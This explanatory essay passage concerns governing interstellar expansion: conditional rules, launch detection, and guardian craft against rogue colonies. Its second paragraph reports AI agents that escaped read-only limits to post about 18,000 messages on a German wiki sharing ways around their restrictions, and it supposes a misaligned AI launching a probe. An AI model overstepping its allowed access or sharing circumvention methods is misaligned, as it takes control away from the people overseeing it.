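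One critic argued in an online discussion that a misaligned superintelligence would make the rules pointless, and that an aligned one would soon improve on them. Even a writer who has sketched several schemes for governing the galaxy expects any plan made today to be very bad and considers alignment more tractable.

This is a strong argument against working out the details of interstellar government now, but it doesn't cover the case in which a misaligned AI launches a probe and people survive. The home civilisation then has to respond within years or decades, possibly without an aligned superintelligence to advise it, and any arrangements for detecting launches and authorising a pursuit would have to exist already.

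As of late 2026, no AI system is close to launching such a probe, because the self-replicating machinery and the interstellar engines don't exist yet. The escapes so far have been in software. Clark reports that in June, AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's found a way to write to an obscure German wiki, although they were only supposed to be able to read the internet. They left about 18,000 posts sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident. Clark suspects that such escapes may become normal as AI becomes more capable, but an interstellar launch would also require an entire industry.

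People disagree about how quickly AI could build that industry. According to Forethought, the people who would have to negotiate the rules don't take them seriously, presumably because they think very rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. Astral Codex Ten contrasts the *AI 2040* plan with a world in which nanobots are eating the solar system in 2033.

A conditional rule would suit both views, because it has almost no downside if the sceptics are right. Forethought suggests rules that take effect only if an intelligence explosion begins, or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. The rules could also expire unless governments renewed them, which would reduce the danger of locking in a mistake. 80,000 Hours thinks countries may find it easier to agree about distant space than about asteroid mining, because they have less immediate self-interest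 at stake. When it wrote its profile, it believed fewer than five people were researching space governance with the long-term future in mind, so a few more researchers could make a real difference even if the total risk is small.

Forethought argues that guardians must be ready before anyone launches a craft that could win a race for space or set off a galaxy-wide disaster, because guardians sent later might be too slow or too weak to stop a colony that had gone rogue. Very slow craft, and craft that can't copy themselves, could leave earlier without much danger. Nobody yet knows exactly how capable a probe would have to be to pose these risks.
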